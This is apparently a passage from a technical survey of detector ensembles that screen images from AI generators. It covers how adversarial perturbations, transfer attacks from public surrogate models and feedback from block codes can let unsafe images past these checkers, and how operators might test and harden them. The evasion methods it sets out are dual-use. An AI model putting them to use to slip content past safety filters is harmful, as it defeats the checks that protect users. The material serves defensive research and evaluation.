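Attacks on one CLIP-based detector also made the other two fail, but two of the convolutional detectors still scored at least 0.93. One of the CLIP-based detectors was trained on the same pictures as those two convolutional detectors, so sharing training pictures was not enough to make detectors fail together. Eddoubi and colleagues then optimised their attack on six detectors at once and tested it on the seventh, whose score fell to between 0.02 and 0.36, so the attacker no longer needed to guess which kind of detector was in use.

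The six usually included a close relative of the seventh, which must have helped. The researchers also optimised against all seven and tested the pictures on nine other detectors. Seven of the nine lost between about 13% and 28% of their normal score, while the other two lost 63% and 81%. Pictures that fool several known detectors can therefore also fool unfamiliar ones, but not reliably.

The attack's budget also matters, since Eddoubi and colleagues do not claim that changes of 16/255 are invisible. They measured each detector's ranking separately and did not report how many pictures fooled all seven at once. An operator considering an any-flag ensemble would need that number, which could be much lower than the damage to each detector suggests.

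## Can detectors be trained to fail differently?

Developers built each available detector to work alone, so any differences in their weaknesses are accidental. Researchers have also tried to create such differences on purpose by changing how an ensemble's members are trained, which part of an image each one receives, or whose output determines the result. Many of these designs did well in their developers' first tests but much worse against stronger attacks.

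### Rewarding disagreement during training

A classifier gives every label a probability. In 2019, Tianyu Pang and colleagues proposed training the members of an ensemble to agree on the correct label but disagree about the others. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019) calls the method adaptive diversity promoting, or ADP. For each training picture, it deletes the correct label from each member's list of probabilities and rescales what remains to length 1. It then measures how far the shortened lists f̃₁ to f̃_K point in different directions:

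diversity = Vol²(f̃₁, …, f̃_K)

The volume is 1 if the lists are all perpendicular and 0 if any two are identical. Training rewards a high volume. Given a picture of a dog, one member might rank "cat" as the second most likely label while another ranks "horse" second, so a change that pushes the first member towards "cat" won't necessarily mislead the other.

ADP's reward cannot work for detectors with only two labels. Removing the correct label's probability leaves a single number, which always becomes 1 after rescaling, so the members' remaining outputs cannot differ. An operator could instead train members to sort content into many categories, but ADP would still not discourage them from all wrongly answering "safe", which is what someone trying to evade an output checker wants.

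ADP also did badly in later tests. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues got past it and twelve other published defences by fitting their attacks to each one. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) points out that the original evaluation also omitted a transfer attack from a surrogate of the defended ensemble. ADP should help against such an attack if it reduces transfer.

Other methods address the weaknesses directly. GAL (2019) penalises members whose gradients point in similar directions. DVERGE (2020) targets the fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues described. It alters a picture until one member's internal representation of it resembles that of a different picture, then trains the other members to label the altered picture by its visible content. *Saliency Diversified Deep Ensemble for Robustness to Adversaries* (2021) summarises DVERGE as training each member on adversarial images made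 for the others.

In *Towards Adversarially Robust Deepfake Detection*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2022) compared ADP, GAL and DVERGE with their own design on telling generated faces from real ones. The robust accuracy of the three older methods fell below 20% under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, and to zero when the attack ran for 1,000 steps. The researchers wanted their own design to win. A task with two labels also puts ADP at a disadvantage, but an output checker has to do this kind of task.

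### Why different gradients are not enough

Two detectors can have perpendicular gradients at the original picture and still fail together, because gradients change as the picture changes. Suppose that a detector's loss is ℓ, and that its gradient changes by at most β for each unit of distance. For any change δ,

ℓ(x + δ) ≤ ℓ(x) + ∇ℓ(x) · δ + (β/2)‖δ‖²

If δ follows another detector's gradient and the two gradients are perpendicular, the middle term is zero, but the last term still grows with the square of δ's length. Suppose the loss must rise by 1 before the detector misses the picture. With β = 0.5, the formula guarantees only that transferred attacks shorter than 2 will fail. For a much smoother detector, with β = 0.05, the guarantee extends to about 6.3.

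TRS, a training method published in 2021, uses this idea. Its developers proved an upper bound on transfer that depends on the similarity of the members' gradients and their smoothness, and the training penalises both similar gradients and abrupt changes. However, this bound only limits an attacker who works on one member. In the linear model of the previous section, even perpendicular gradients made a joint attack on *k* members only √*k* times harder.

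### Giving each member a different version of the picture

Another way to vary the members is to change their input. In *ATHENA*, Meng, Su and colleagues (2020) trained many copies of one classifier, each on pictures transformed in a particular way, such as by rotation, compression or noise removal. They used 72 transformations for handwritten digits and 22 for CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. At test time, each copy applies its own transformation to the picture, and the ensemble combines the copies' answers by voting or averaging.

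Varied treatments helped against an attacker who did not know about the defence. Meng and colleagues built attacks on an unprotected classifier and tried them on ensembles that used only rotations, only shifts or a mixture of treatments. On CIFAR-100, the mixed ensembles had error rates at least 20% lower than the next best.

The advantage shrank when the attacker knew more. In one test, the attacker trained a surrogate model on the ensemble's answers and used it to create the attacks. With changes limited to 0.05 of the colour range (about 13/255), the attacks fooled a 12-member ensemble 60.2% of the time, compared with 72.2% for the same procedure against the unprotected classifier.

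Meng and colleagues tested a 22-member ensemble on CIFAR-100 against an attacker with full knowledge of it. The attacker altered each picture to try to fool one member after another until most had failed. The researchers capped the magnitude of the change at a fraction of the picture's own magnitude. With a cap of 0.05, 7.4% of the attacked pictures fooled the majority vote. With a cap of 0.275, 71.8% did, and the pictures fooled 18 members on average.

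Meng and colleagues stress that these successful attacks were slow and distorted the pictures heavily. But they took 34 seconds per picture, which would hardly deter someone who wants to get one picture past a checker. The distortion may come from the method, which added a crude one-step change for each member in turn instead of looking for one small change that worked on all of them. When the researchers optimised against many members together, attacks succeeded more often as the attacker learned about more members, without needing larger changes.

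For an output checker, this design would mean running several treated copies of one detector. Wang and colleagues found that attacks built through one purifier often worked through the others when the classifier behind them was the same, so one attack might fool several of the copies.

### Splitting a picture's frequencies

Hooda and colleagues' own design, called D3 at first and D4 in the final version, is closer to image safety and separates its detectors more. It detects deepfakes, here meaning pictures that a model has generated or altered. It would be useless in an output checker, where every picture is generated, but safety detectors might be able to use the same structure.

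Any picture can be written as a sum of wave patterns, from broad, low-frequency ones that carry the large shapes to fine, high-frequency ones that carry the detail. The *discrete cosine transform* measures the strength of each pattern. Many image generators leave traces throughout this range of frequencies. Hooda and colleagues found that a small network could recognise generated faces almost perfectly from about 3% of the frequencies, chosen at random.

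They therefore divided the frequencies among two, four or eight detectors, setting to zero the frequencies outside each detector's share. Each detector is an adversarially trained four-layer convolutional network. The division can be random, or it can deal out the frequencies in order of how much attacks exploit them, so that no detector is an easy target. On unaltered pictures, even the eight-way ensemble ranked a random deepfake above a random real picture more than 99% of the time.

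Because no two members use the same frequency, their gradients are always perpendicular. Let Tᵢ be the operation that extracts member *i*'s frequencies, and gᵢ the gradient of that member's loss with respect to them. Measured on the whole picture, the gradient is Tᵢᵀgᵢ, and for any two members

(Tᵢᵀgᵢ) · (Tⱼᵀgⱼ) = gᵢᵀ(TᵢTⱼᵀ)gⱼ = 0

since TᵢTⱼᵀ is zero when the two shares do not overlap. This is the case in the previous section's table where the cosine between members is exactly 0. ADP, GAL and DVERGE can only encourage differences during training, whereas this design guarantees one.

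Hooda and colleagues also calculated how many mutually perpendicular changes can fool the whole ensemble. If all *n* members are equally hard to fool and the any-flag rule applies, the number is approximately

ε²‖g‖² / (nγ²)

where ε is the longest change allowed, ‖g‖ the length of a member's gradient and γ the rise in loss needed to fool it. Adding members reduces the number of successful directions, but an attacker needs only one. The formula gives at least one as soon as ε reaches √*n* times the change that fools a single member, which agrees with the linear model.

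### What stronger attacks did to the frequency ensembles

An early version of the paper reports unusually detailed attacks by an adversary with full knowledge. The ensembles averaged their members' scores, and the obvious attack follows the gradient of that average. If one member has a much larger gradient than the others, the attack mostly targets that member. Hooda and colleagues corrected for this by scaling every member's gradient to the same length before averaging. With 500 steps and a budget of 1/255, this correction alone reduced the four-member ensemble's robust accuracy from 87.9% to 26.5%.

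The table shows robust accuracy under the corrected attack.

| Detectors | 100 steps, budget 8/255 | 500 steps, budget 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| One, using all frequencies | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Two | 27.6% | 23.4% |
| Four | 79.0% | 26.5% |
| Eight | 60.0% | 1.2% |

Every change allowed at 1/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so true robust accuracy cannot be higher at the larger budget. The figures of 79.0% and 60.0% must therefore be far too high, because the attack with fewer steps failed to find changes that would have succeeded.

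A later version has the same problem. It reports robust accuracy above 99.5% for perturbations of 32/255 under AutoAttack, but only 61% for perturbations of 8/255 when the attack had 1,000 steps. If both figures describe the same ensemble, the first must overstate its robustness.

The theoretical measure also poorly predicted which ensemble would best resist attack. Hooda and colleagues estimated an average of 5 successful perpendicular directions for the single detector, 2 for two members, 0.5 for four and 0.006 for eight. The eight-member ensemble was the weakest of the three under the 500-step attack, although by that estimate it should have been by far the hardest to attack. The estimates assume that losses rise in a straight line, and an attack that takes hundreds of steps can exploit the way they curve.

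Some benefit survived the 500-step attack. A single detector using half the frequencies kept only 0.1% robust accuracy, while two such detectors together kept 23.4%. The detectors were almost useless alone against this attack, so the gain must have come from combining them.

The design did better when the attacker did not know how the frequencies had been divided. Hooda and colleagues attacked one randomly divided ensemble and tested the resulting pictures on others with different random divisions. The two-member ensembles still classified at least 93% of the pictures correctly, but the eight-member ones classified at most 38% correctly. The researchers suggest that very fine divisions make the ensembles resemble one another. With one frequency per detector, every division would be identical.

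The final version claims resistance only to attackers without access to the detectors, and leaves defence against attackers with full knowledge of them to future work. In its tests, the most successful attack evaded D4 28% of the time, compared with more than 90% for the other defences tested.

Safety detectors probably could not divide the work this way. Traces of a generator may appear at every frequency, but recognising a weapon or a naked body depends on shapes that a detector may not be able to reconstruct from a quarter of the spectrum. Hooda and colleagues tried their design on CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles, which is closer to that task. An ensemble of four had a robust accuracy of 59.8% against perturbations of 1/255, compared with 1.7% for a single model, but only 1.2% at 4/255. The researchers suspect that another way of dividing the images would work better for ordinary objects.

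### When an attack fails for the wrong reason

An attacker who follows gradients can fail because no change to the image would fool the ensemble, or because the gradients do not lead to a change that would. The second kind of failure offers little protection, since a better search can succeed. Ensembles are prone to it because the rule that combines their members can hide useful gradients. For example, if a member is extremely confident, a small change to the image hardly affects the probability it outputs, so the gradient almost disappears.

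*Strength in Numbers* (Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues, 2018) tested a pair of ordinary classifiers that differed only in their random starting values. After 20 steps of attack at 8/255, the pair still classified 38% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, compared with 9% for one classifier. After 500 steps, its accuracy had fallen to 2%. Someone who stopped at 20 steps would have concluded that adding a second classifier made the system four times as robust.

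A more elaborate design ran into the same problem in 2024. In *Ensemble Everything Everywhere*, Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan gave one network a picture at several resolutions and combined predictions from several of its layers, using a rule intended to stop a few fooled predictions from deciding the result. The system did well against standard attacks, and the changes those attacks made to pictures looked to people like features of the wrong class. That seemed a sign of real robustness, because attacks on ordinary classifiers usually produce what looks like noise.

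Later that year, Jie Zhang and colleagues showed that the randomness in the system and its combining rule had made its gradients unhelpful to attackers. Once they adapted their attack to both, most of the reported robustness disappeared. They used standard techniques, which suggests the original tests were too weak. The case also shows that meaningful-looking changes do not prove a defence works.

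### Adding a detector of tampering

An ensemble of safety detectors could also include a tampering detector. Unlike another safety detector, it could force the attacker to satisfy conflicting requirements, because a change that helps a picture get past the safety detectors may make the tampering detector more likely to flag it. A single tampering detector could also cover every category of unsafe content.

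Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026) describe a recent example in *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*. They compare a picture's CLIP embedding with those of ten phrases, such as "An image with corrupted pixels" and "An image with high-frequency noise". They do the same for 200 unaltered pictures and find the weighted combination of the ten similarities that varies most across those pictures. They then use that combination to score new pictures for tampering. This calculation needs no examples of attacks, but the researchers chose the phrases by how well they worked on a validation set, and they found the plainest phrase they tried, "A noisy image", useless.

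Krakover and colleagues tested the detector on seven attacks against four classifiers, and measured how often it ranked an altered picture above an unaltered one. It did so between 95% and nearly 100% of the time for PGD at 8/255, but only 63% to 86% of the time for DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which search for the smallest change that fools the classifier. They explain that CLIP is sensitive to noise, which is what most attacks add, whereas these two mostly alter a picture along its existing edges.

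Even the detectors with better results still miss altered pictures at false-alarm rates an operator could accept. If the scores of altered and unaltered pictures follow bell curves of equal width, a detector that correctly ranks 98% of pairs, each with one altered and one unaltered picture, catches about 80% of altered pictures while wrongly flagging 2% of unaltered ones. A detector that correctly ranks 78% of pairs catches only about 17% of altered pictures at the same false-alarm rate.

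All seven attacks targeted only the classifier, so the results apply only to attackers who don't know about the tampering detector. Carlini and Wagner, and later He and colleagues, showed that attackers who knew about earlier tampering detectors could evade them. This one may be especially easy to evade together with CLIP-based safety detectors, because its score comes from the same kind of embedding. The score is a single number, while the embedding has hundreds of dimensions, so an attacker can change the embedding in many ways without raising the score.

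Meng and colleagues' results show how misleading such tests can be. They added a tampering detector to their ensemble of digit classifiers, and it caught 89.8% of the pictures from their full-knowledge attack. But that attack was designed with knowledge of only the classifiers, not the detector. The detector was also Feinman's, which had already proved useless on CIFAR-10.

A tampering detector used to check a generator's output would also have to learn what the generator's normal pictures look like. Krakover and colleagues warn that their method needs unaltered examples representative of the pictures it will receive. Generated pictures can contain odd textures and distortions that nobody added deliberately, so a detector calibrated on photographs might block many untampered pictures.

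### Choosing members at random

An output checker could run one randomly chosen detector on each image instead of running them all, so that an attacker doesn't know which one to fool. Rafael Pinot and colleagues argued in 2020 that a random choice between classifiers can resist a strong attacker better than any single fixed classifier. Hassan Dbouk and Naresh Shanbhag replied in 2022 that the usual attack, which follows the members' average gradient, is unreliable against such systems. Using an attack designed for random ensembles, they found that these ensembles were more vulnerable than one ordinary adversarially trained model.

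An operator who can run all the detectors will never catch more attacked pictures by choosing one at random than by using the any-flag rule with the same detectors and thresholds. Suppose a picture fools two of three detectors. The any-flag rule always blocks it, while a checker that picks one detector at random passes it two times out of three. Random choice uses less computing and raises fewer false alarms, because only one detector examines each picture.

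Meng and colleagues used random choice as the baseline for comparing other combining rules. Under one attack on CIFAR-100, random choice misclassified 52.3% of pictures, while averaging all the members misclassified 34.6%.

An operator can also choose at random between whole ensembles. Hooda and colleagues did this with five two-member ensembles that divided the frequencies differently, and robust accuracy at 1/255 rose by up to about 70 percentage points. However, their attack followed the average gradient across the pool, the approach Dbouk and Shanbhag criticised, so the true gain may be smaller.

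### What a certificate would guarantee

Repeated failures under better attacks are a reason to prefer a mathematical guarantee. Jonas and Evans proved such guarantees for ensembles of digit classifiers by checking every change within a limit. *Randomised smoothing* takes less computation and works on larger pictures. It adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer. If the vote is one-sided enough, a calculation gives a distance within which no change to the picture can alter the answer, with a small statistical risk that the guarantee is wrong.

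Certificates combine easily under the any-flag rule. If one member's certificate guarantees that it will flag every version of an unsafe picture within a certain distance, the ensemble will flag them too, whatever the other members do. If three members have certified distances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 for a picture, the any-flag ensemble has a certified distance of at least 0.5, and a majority vote has one of at least 0.3. Adding uncertified members to the any-flag ensemble leaves its guarantee unchanged.

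The guarantee applies to one picture and one kind of change. It does not cover an unsafe picture that the detector misses even without an attack, a change larger than the certified distance, or a different unsafe picture made with a new prompt. A certified detector can also be wrong about most pictures. Meng and colleagues tested randomised smoothing on CIFAR-100, using only pictures that an unprotected classifier had labelled correctly before the attack. The smoothed classifier's error rate stayed between 56.8% and 65.4% as the attacks changed, but on unaltered and weakly attacked pictures it did worse than the unprotected classifier.

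### Adversarial training compared with diversity

An operator with enough computing power for two detectors could use it for an ensemble of two or for one larger model, and could adversarially train either. Grefenstette and colleagues compared these options on CIFAR-10. Each of their ensembles averaged the predictions of models that differed only in their random starting values. They tested the models with a 500-step attack that had a perturbation budget of 8/255.

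| System | Relative size | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary classifier | 1 | 95% | 4% |
| Two ordinary classifiers | 2 | 95% | 2% |
| One adversarially trained classifier | 1 | 84% | 44% |
| One larger adversarially trained classifier | about 2 | 85% | 47% |
| Two classifiers, adversarially trained separately | 2 | not reported | 47% |
| Two classifiers, adversarially trained together | 2 | 87% | 52% |

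Adversarial training helped by far the most, raising one classifier's robust accuracy by 40 percentage points. Adding a second ordinary classifier did not improve robust accuracy. Two separately trained robust classifiers did no better than one model of the same total size. Wang and colleagues found that adversarially trained models share weaknesses, which may be part of the reason.

Training the two classifiers together gained another five points. Each training step attacks their averaged prediction and then adjusts both to resist that attack, so they train against the joint attack that the ensemble will later face. Four jointly trained classifiers did little or no better than two, scoring 52% to 53% under a 20-step attack, compared with 52% for two.

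The sizes in the table determine how much compute each system needs to run, but adversarial training also takes a lot of compute. Grefenstette and colleagues computed a seven-step attack for every batch of training pictures. The training also lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by 8 to 11 points. A similar drop could make a safety detector miss more unsafe pictures and block more harmless ones, even when no one is attacking it.

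Joint training also works better with averaging than with the any-flag rule. Grefenstette and colleagues' four-classifier ensemble was right on 88% of unaltered pictures, but its members were right on only 49% to 79% when tested separately. The members had learned to compensate for one another's mistakes. If safety detectors trained this way were as unreliable individually, an any-flag checker could block many harmless pictures, because it blocks a picture when even one detector flags it.

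An operator who downloads finished detectors would have to retrain them to use this method, which is impossible with a closed model. The comparison is also weak evidence about ensembles whose members already have different encoders, because Grefenstette and colleagues gave both members the same architecture and training pictures. A second member that differed more might have improved on a single adversarially trained classifier by more than three points.

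## What can an outside attacker do against a hosted image generator?

Laboratory tests usually give the attacker either a copy of one model or the whole ensemble. A user of a hosted image generator falls between these cases. They may guess roughly which kinds of detector the service runs, but they don't have a copy of every member. They also can't alter the finished image before the check, and they see only the final decision. Each of these limits affects how much an ensemble helps.

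### Control of the pixels

Nearly all the attacks described so far add a computed change directly to the picture the detector receives. A user who types a prompt can't do that, because the prompt influences what the picture shows but doesn't precisely control individual colour values.

This limit protects a single detector as much as an ensemble, but it changes which failures matter. A user who controls only the prompt has to find unsafe pictures that every detector in the ensemble misses even when no one has tampered with the image. Detectors make many ordinary errors. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compared three checkers with human labels on 400 generated images. Stable Diffusion's filter matched the labels on 59.0% of them, a detector called Unsafe Diffusion on 73.5% and a moderation API on 89.2%. The disagreements include false alarms as well as misses.

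Detectors also give conflicting results on such pictures. When Quaye and colleagues generated images from prompts meant to elicit violence, Stable Diffusion's filter flagged 37.6%, NudeNet 25.5% and Q16 20.5%. The first two are designed to detect only sexual content, so some of their flags were probably mistakes or responses to nudity. An ensemble that blocks an image when any detector flags it would stop more of these pictures than any single detector, but some of the extra blocks would be mistakes.

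An ensemble is particularly useful when the service also limits repeated attempts. Suppose a service suspends an account after 20 blocked pictures. If a single detector misses 10% of unsafe pictures, the chance that at least one gets through before the suspension is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. With an ensemble that misses 1%, the chance is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. These figures assume that the attempts are independent, but a user may notice that the checker tends to miss a certain style and keep asking for it. The ensemble then helps only if its members don't share that weakness. Three of the detectors in UnsafeBench did share a weakness, for pictures that looked like paintings.

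A user who uploads a picture for editing controls every pixel of the input, so they are closer to the attacker in laboratory tests. The generator usually redraws the picture, so a change made to fool a detector may not survive. But Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) lists occasional copying from the user's picture into the result as a known limitation. Some services restrict uploads for other reasons. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), the video generator did not accept video uploads at launch and limited uploads of pictures of realistic people.

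Services also check uploads before generation. For ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI uses the same model to check uploads and final images. This gives the service two chances to catch a harmful edit, but a weakness in that model could affect both checks.

Some users may not need to fool the checker, because the same generator can have weaker safeguards on another site or app. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) describes such a case with Grok, xAI's chatbot. Around half of a sample of 20,000 images that Grok generated on the social network X over the New Year showed people in minimal attire. By mid-January the share had fallen below 10%, but Grok's own website and app still produced far more explicit pictures, including full nudity. An ensemble that checked only the images generated on X would not have blocked those pictures.

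### One decision for the whole ensemble

An attacker facing a single detector knows they have fooled it as soon as a picture appears. If an ensemble of four detectors blocks every picture that at least one of them flags, a picture that fools three gets the same response as one that fools none. The attacker can't tell whether they are making progress or which detector is still blocking the picture. This makes the ensemble harder to get past, but tests that give the attacker every detector's score don't measure that benefit. The benefit shrinks if the detectors tend to fail together.

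Many services reveal more than whether a picture was blocked, because honest developers need to know why. Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen*, which covers one of Google's image generators, describes optional codes for blocked content. Each code identifies the category of harm, such as violence or hate, and usually shows whether the prompt or the finished picture triggered the block. Developers can also request category scores, rounded to one decimal place, for pictures that pass. The service returns no scores for blocked pictures, and Google Cloud always withholds the scores of some sensitive filters. Google Cloud publishes a nearly identical list of codes for its Gemini image models.

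A category code can undo part of the ensemble's advantage by revealing which detector flagged the picture, if each detector covers a different category. The user learns much less when several detectors cover the same category and share a code, so an ensemble built to resist attacks should leak less through these codes than one built to cover many categories.

Research on language models gives some idea of how much this information helps an attacker. *STACK* (2025) tested attacks on systems that run several text safeguards in sequence. The strongest attack succeeded 71% of the time when the attacker could work on each safeguard separately. When the attacker couldn't do that and had to develop the attack on substitute models, it succeeded 33% of the time. The two attacks used different methods, so hidden feedback may not explain the whole difference.

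*STACK* recommends that operators hide which component blocked a request. It also recommends running every component even after one has flagged the request, so that attackers can't use the response time to infer which one blocked it. Running every component uses the computing time that a cascade would save.

### Surrogates from several public families

An attacker who doesn't know which detectors are in the ensemble can make a reasonable guess. *InGuard* (2026) names Stable Diffusion's filter, Q16, NudeNet and a CLIP-based classifier from LAION as widely deployed, and all four are public. Even if the guess is wrong, an attack built on several different surrogate models is more likely to work on an unfamiliar detector than one built on a single model. It depends less on one model's quirks and more on weaknesses the models share, which the hidden detector may well have too.

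Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, tested this idea on five classifiers of everyday objects. They took 100 pictures that all five had labelled correctly, and attacked each classifier with versions altered to fool the other four. The table shows how many of the altered pictures each classifier still labelled correctly, so a lower figure means a more successful attack.

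| Hidden classifier | After attacks built on one other classifier | After attacks built on the other four |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 19–39% | 0% |
| ResNet-101 | 13–38% | 1% |
| ResNet-50 | 17–34% | 2% |
| VGG-16 | 19–21% | 6% |
| GoogLeNet | 5–18% | 5% |

The results for the three ResNets overstate how well the method works against an unfamiliar architecture, because the surrogates always included two other ResNets. VGG-16 had no close relative among its surrogates, so its drop from about 20% to 6% is better evidence. Against GoogLeNet, four surrogates did no better than VGG-16 alone, although they needed a smaller change. All the changes were large, with a root-mean-square size of about 17 on the 0-to-255 scale for four surrogates and about 23 for one. All five classifiers learned from the same pictures, so the experiment can't show how much separate training data would have helped.

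Attacks of this size transferred well even though Liu and colleagues found that the classifiers' gradients were almost perpendicular at the original pictures.

The researchers then sent attacked pictures to Clarifai, a commercial service whose models and training data they did not know. Of the attacks meant to produce a particular wrong label, 57% of those built on VGG-16 made the service return labels unrelated to the picture. This rose to 76% for attacks built on four surrogate models. The researchers themselves judged whether the labels were unrelated. They could also submit altered pictures directly to Clarifai, whereas a user of an image generator can't submit pictures directly to its output checker.

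The case for a diverse ensemble is weaker when its detectors are based on public models. An operator might combine a convolutional network, a transformer and a VLM judge, but an attacker can include a public example of each among the surrogate models used to craft the attack. It is still hard to predict whether the attack will work on the operator's detectors. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports transfer rates from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the models and data.

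### What a private member adds

Under the any-flag rule, a private detector, one that outsiders can't download, can catch attacks that fool every public detector. Suppose an ensemble contains three public detectors and one private one. An attacker can optimise against copies of the public three, but can fool the private one only if the attack transfers to it. If the attack always fools the public detectors and transfers to the private one 20% of the time, the ensemble misses 20% of the attacked pictures. A fourth public detector would help only by making the attacker's change larger or less likely to transfer. A second private detector with different weaknesses could help much more.

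Keeping a detector's files secret is not enough to make it private in this sense. If a company trains a small classifier on top of public CLIP, outsiders still have the encoder, and Huang and colleagues found single patterns that disrupted many versions of CLIP. An ensemble member with its own encoder, trained on the operator's own data, gives attackers less to copy. That data could include pictures from the operator's generator that reviewers have already labelled. Training on those pictures might also improve ordinary accuracy, since *InGuard* notes that detectors may need adapting to move from natural to generated images. But if the private data resembles public collections, the new encoder may still learn many of the same fragile features.

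Outsiders can learn about a secret model by using it. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) sent 800 queries to each of Amazon's and Google's commercial classification services and trained substitute models on the answers. Attacks built on the substitutes made Amazon's service misclassify 96.19% of inputs and Google's 88.94%.

The task was easier than copying an output checker. Liu and colleagues point out that in this line of work the attacker controlled the training data of the model under attack. Users of an image generator don't control the checker's training data, and their queries pass through the generator before they reach the checker. The figures therefore don't show how quickly someone could copy a commercial output checker, but they are a good reason to assume that secrecy is temporary and to limit attempts.

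### What developers disclose about their checkers

The clearest public description of a combined output check is OpenAI's for Sora 2, which pairs classifiers for child sexual abuse material with a general policy model. OpenAI doesn't state which encoders these detectors use, what data they share or how much they overlap on child sexual abuse material.

OpenAI tested the whole Sora 2 safety system on videos made from adversarial prompts. Depending on the category, the system blocked 95.1% to 99.7% of unsafe videos and passed 94.6% to 99.1% of harmless ones. These combined figures don't show how much any individual detector contributed.

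Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes classification models for its Azure OpenAI service, which includes image generators. The models cover hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, each at four levels of severity. Microsoft elsewhere calls the system an "ensemble of classification models", but the documentation doesn't specify whether each category has several detectors or only one. Using one detector per category would add coverage without adding resistance to attack.

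Microsoft also says that if the filter fails or takes too long, the request still completes without filtering, and the response includes an error notice. Its example is a text request, but if image requests work the same way, a slow ensemble could leave more images unchecked. An operator would then have to weigh an extra detector's accuracy against the delay it adds.

Google discloses less about its detectors. Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 3.1 Flash Image mentions only "safety filtering". Google Cloud lists two codes for sexual content in a finished Imagen picture but one for violence. The two codes for sexual content might correspond to two filters, or equally to two rules applied by one model.

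None of these documents shows that a service runs several detectors with different encoders on the same kind of unsafe picture. Withholding such details may slow attackers, but it also keeps customers from judging whether the detectors really differ.

### Tests of checkers in combination

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Mirage* that they evaded three output checkers of different designs, testing each one alone. An image that gets past one checker might still fail another, so these results don't show whether the attack would work against all three combined.

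OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports a test of two safeguards, one that checks the prompt and one that checks the generated image. OpenAI generated images from prompts designed to break its rules, and an automated grader judged each image ten times. OpenAI then recorded whether the prompt check, the image check or both would have caught each violating image. The table converts these results into miss rates. Its last column multiplies the two separate rates to give the combined miss rate expected if the misses were independent.

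| Generator mode | Violating images | Missed by prompt check | Missed by image check | Missed by both | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 685 | 22.8% | 12.7% | 3.9% | 2.9% |
| Thinking | 464 | 52.2% | 23.1% | 12.5% | 12.0% |

The correlations between the misses are only about 0.08 and 0.02, probably because one check examines the request and the other examines the result. The pair therefore performs almost as well as the ideal calculation predicts. An operator might gain more from adding a check that uses different evidence than from adding another image detector.

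Both checks did worse in thinking mode, where the generator reasons before drawing. OpenAI explains that this mode turns many harmful requests into safe pictures, so only 6.7% of its images broke the rules, compared with 22.0% in standard mode. The remaining violations may have been harder to recognise.

The test has two important limits. It counts only images that the grader recognised as violations, so it misses any that fooled the grader and both checks. It also used a fixed set of prompts that nobody adapted to the safeguards. OpenAI gives a similar warning about its tests of ChatGPT Images 2.5.

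Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a combination of seven safeguards against attackers who adapted to it, but the safeguards protected a language model rather than an image generator. A guard model alone cut the success rate of one kind of attack from 74% to 3%. Another safeguard, which compares the model's answers across slightly altered copies of a request, cut it only to 65%, and the other five made no measurable difference. The guard model let through 19% of attacks of a second kind.

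Wherever the data allowed a comparison, more attacks got past the assembled system than Alotaibi and Ahmed had estimated from testing its members separately.

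## How should such an ensemble be tested?

Detectors that do well separately can still fail on the same pictures, so an operator has to test the whole ensemble. The test could also help settle the disagreement between supporters and critics if it measured how many attacked pictures the ensemble stops that a single good detector would miss, and how much of that advantage remains when the attacker knows every detector in it.

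### Fair comparisons

The operator should compare the ensemble with its best member working alone, because if that member does as well, the others only add computing time and false alarms. The operator should also compare the ensemble with one stronger model that uses as much computing time per picture as the whole ensemble. If that model does as well, the operator gains nothing from having different detectors.

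All three systems should be compared at the same false-alarm rate, because a system can always catch more by blocking more. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combined four filters, two for prompts and two for pictures. Averaged over 14 kinds of content, 8.9% of prompts still led to a risky picture with the ensemble, compared with 11.9% with the best single filter, a keyword list. But the researchers had written that list for their own collection of prompts. The main paper also doesn't report how many harmless requests each filter blocked, so the ensemble may have done better simply by blocking more of everything.

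Testers should set the thresholds with one collection of safe pictures and measure false alarms with another. They should also settle the attack's details before they see the test pictures. *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?* (2026), which attacked CLIP and two adversarially trained versions of it, used 2,000 pictures for exploration and drew its final test pictures from 3,000 others.

The test should also measure false alarms on safe pictures that have been attacked, because an attacker may want harmless pictures blocked, for instance to stop other people from editing them. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) reports such attacks on Llama Guard 3 Vision, using only cases that the guard had already passed. At a budget of 8/255, the strongest attack made the guard flag between 56% and 95% of one collection, depending on the questions that came with the pictures. The any-flag rule makes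 such attacks easier, because the attacker needs to fool only one member of the ensemble.

### What to measure

The main result is the joint miss rate for each category of unsafe content. An overall rate could look good because three detectors cover sexual content, even if only one covers self-harm. The rate should include unsafe images that every detector misses without any attack, since users would see those too.

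A table showing how often attacks built against each detector also fool each of the others helps explain the joint miss rate. For each pair, testers use only unsafe images that both detectors flagged before the attack. The table should also show how often each attack fools the detector it was built against.

Testers can't infer these measurements from whether two encoders belong to the same family. *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026) describes almost empty pictures that an encoder matches to a chosen target. Pictures made for one version of CLIP succeeded 93.9% of the time on that version, but only 1.1% of the time on a version that divides pictures into larger patches. Huang and colleagues' patterns, by contrast, disrupted many versions of CLIP at once. Whether two related encoders share a weakness can depend on the kind of attack, so testers should fill in the table using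 more than one kind.

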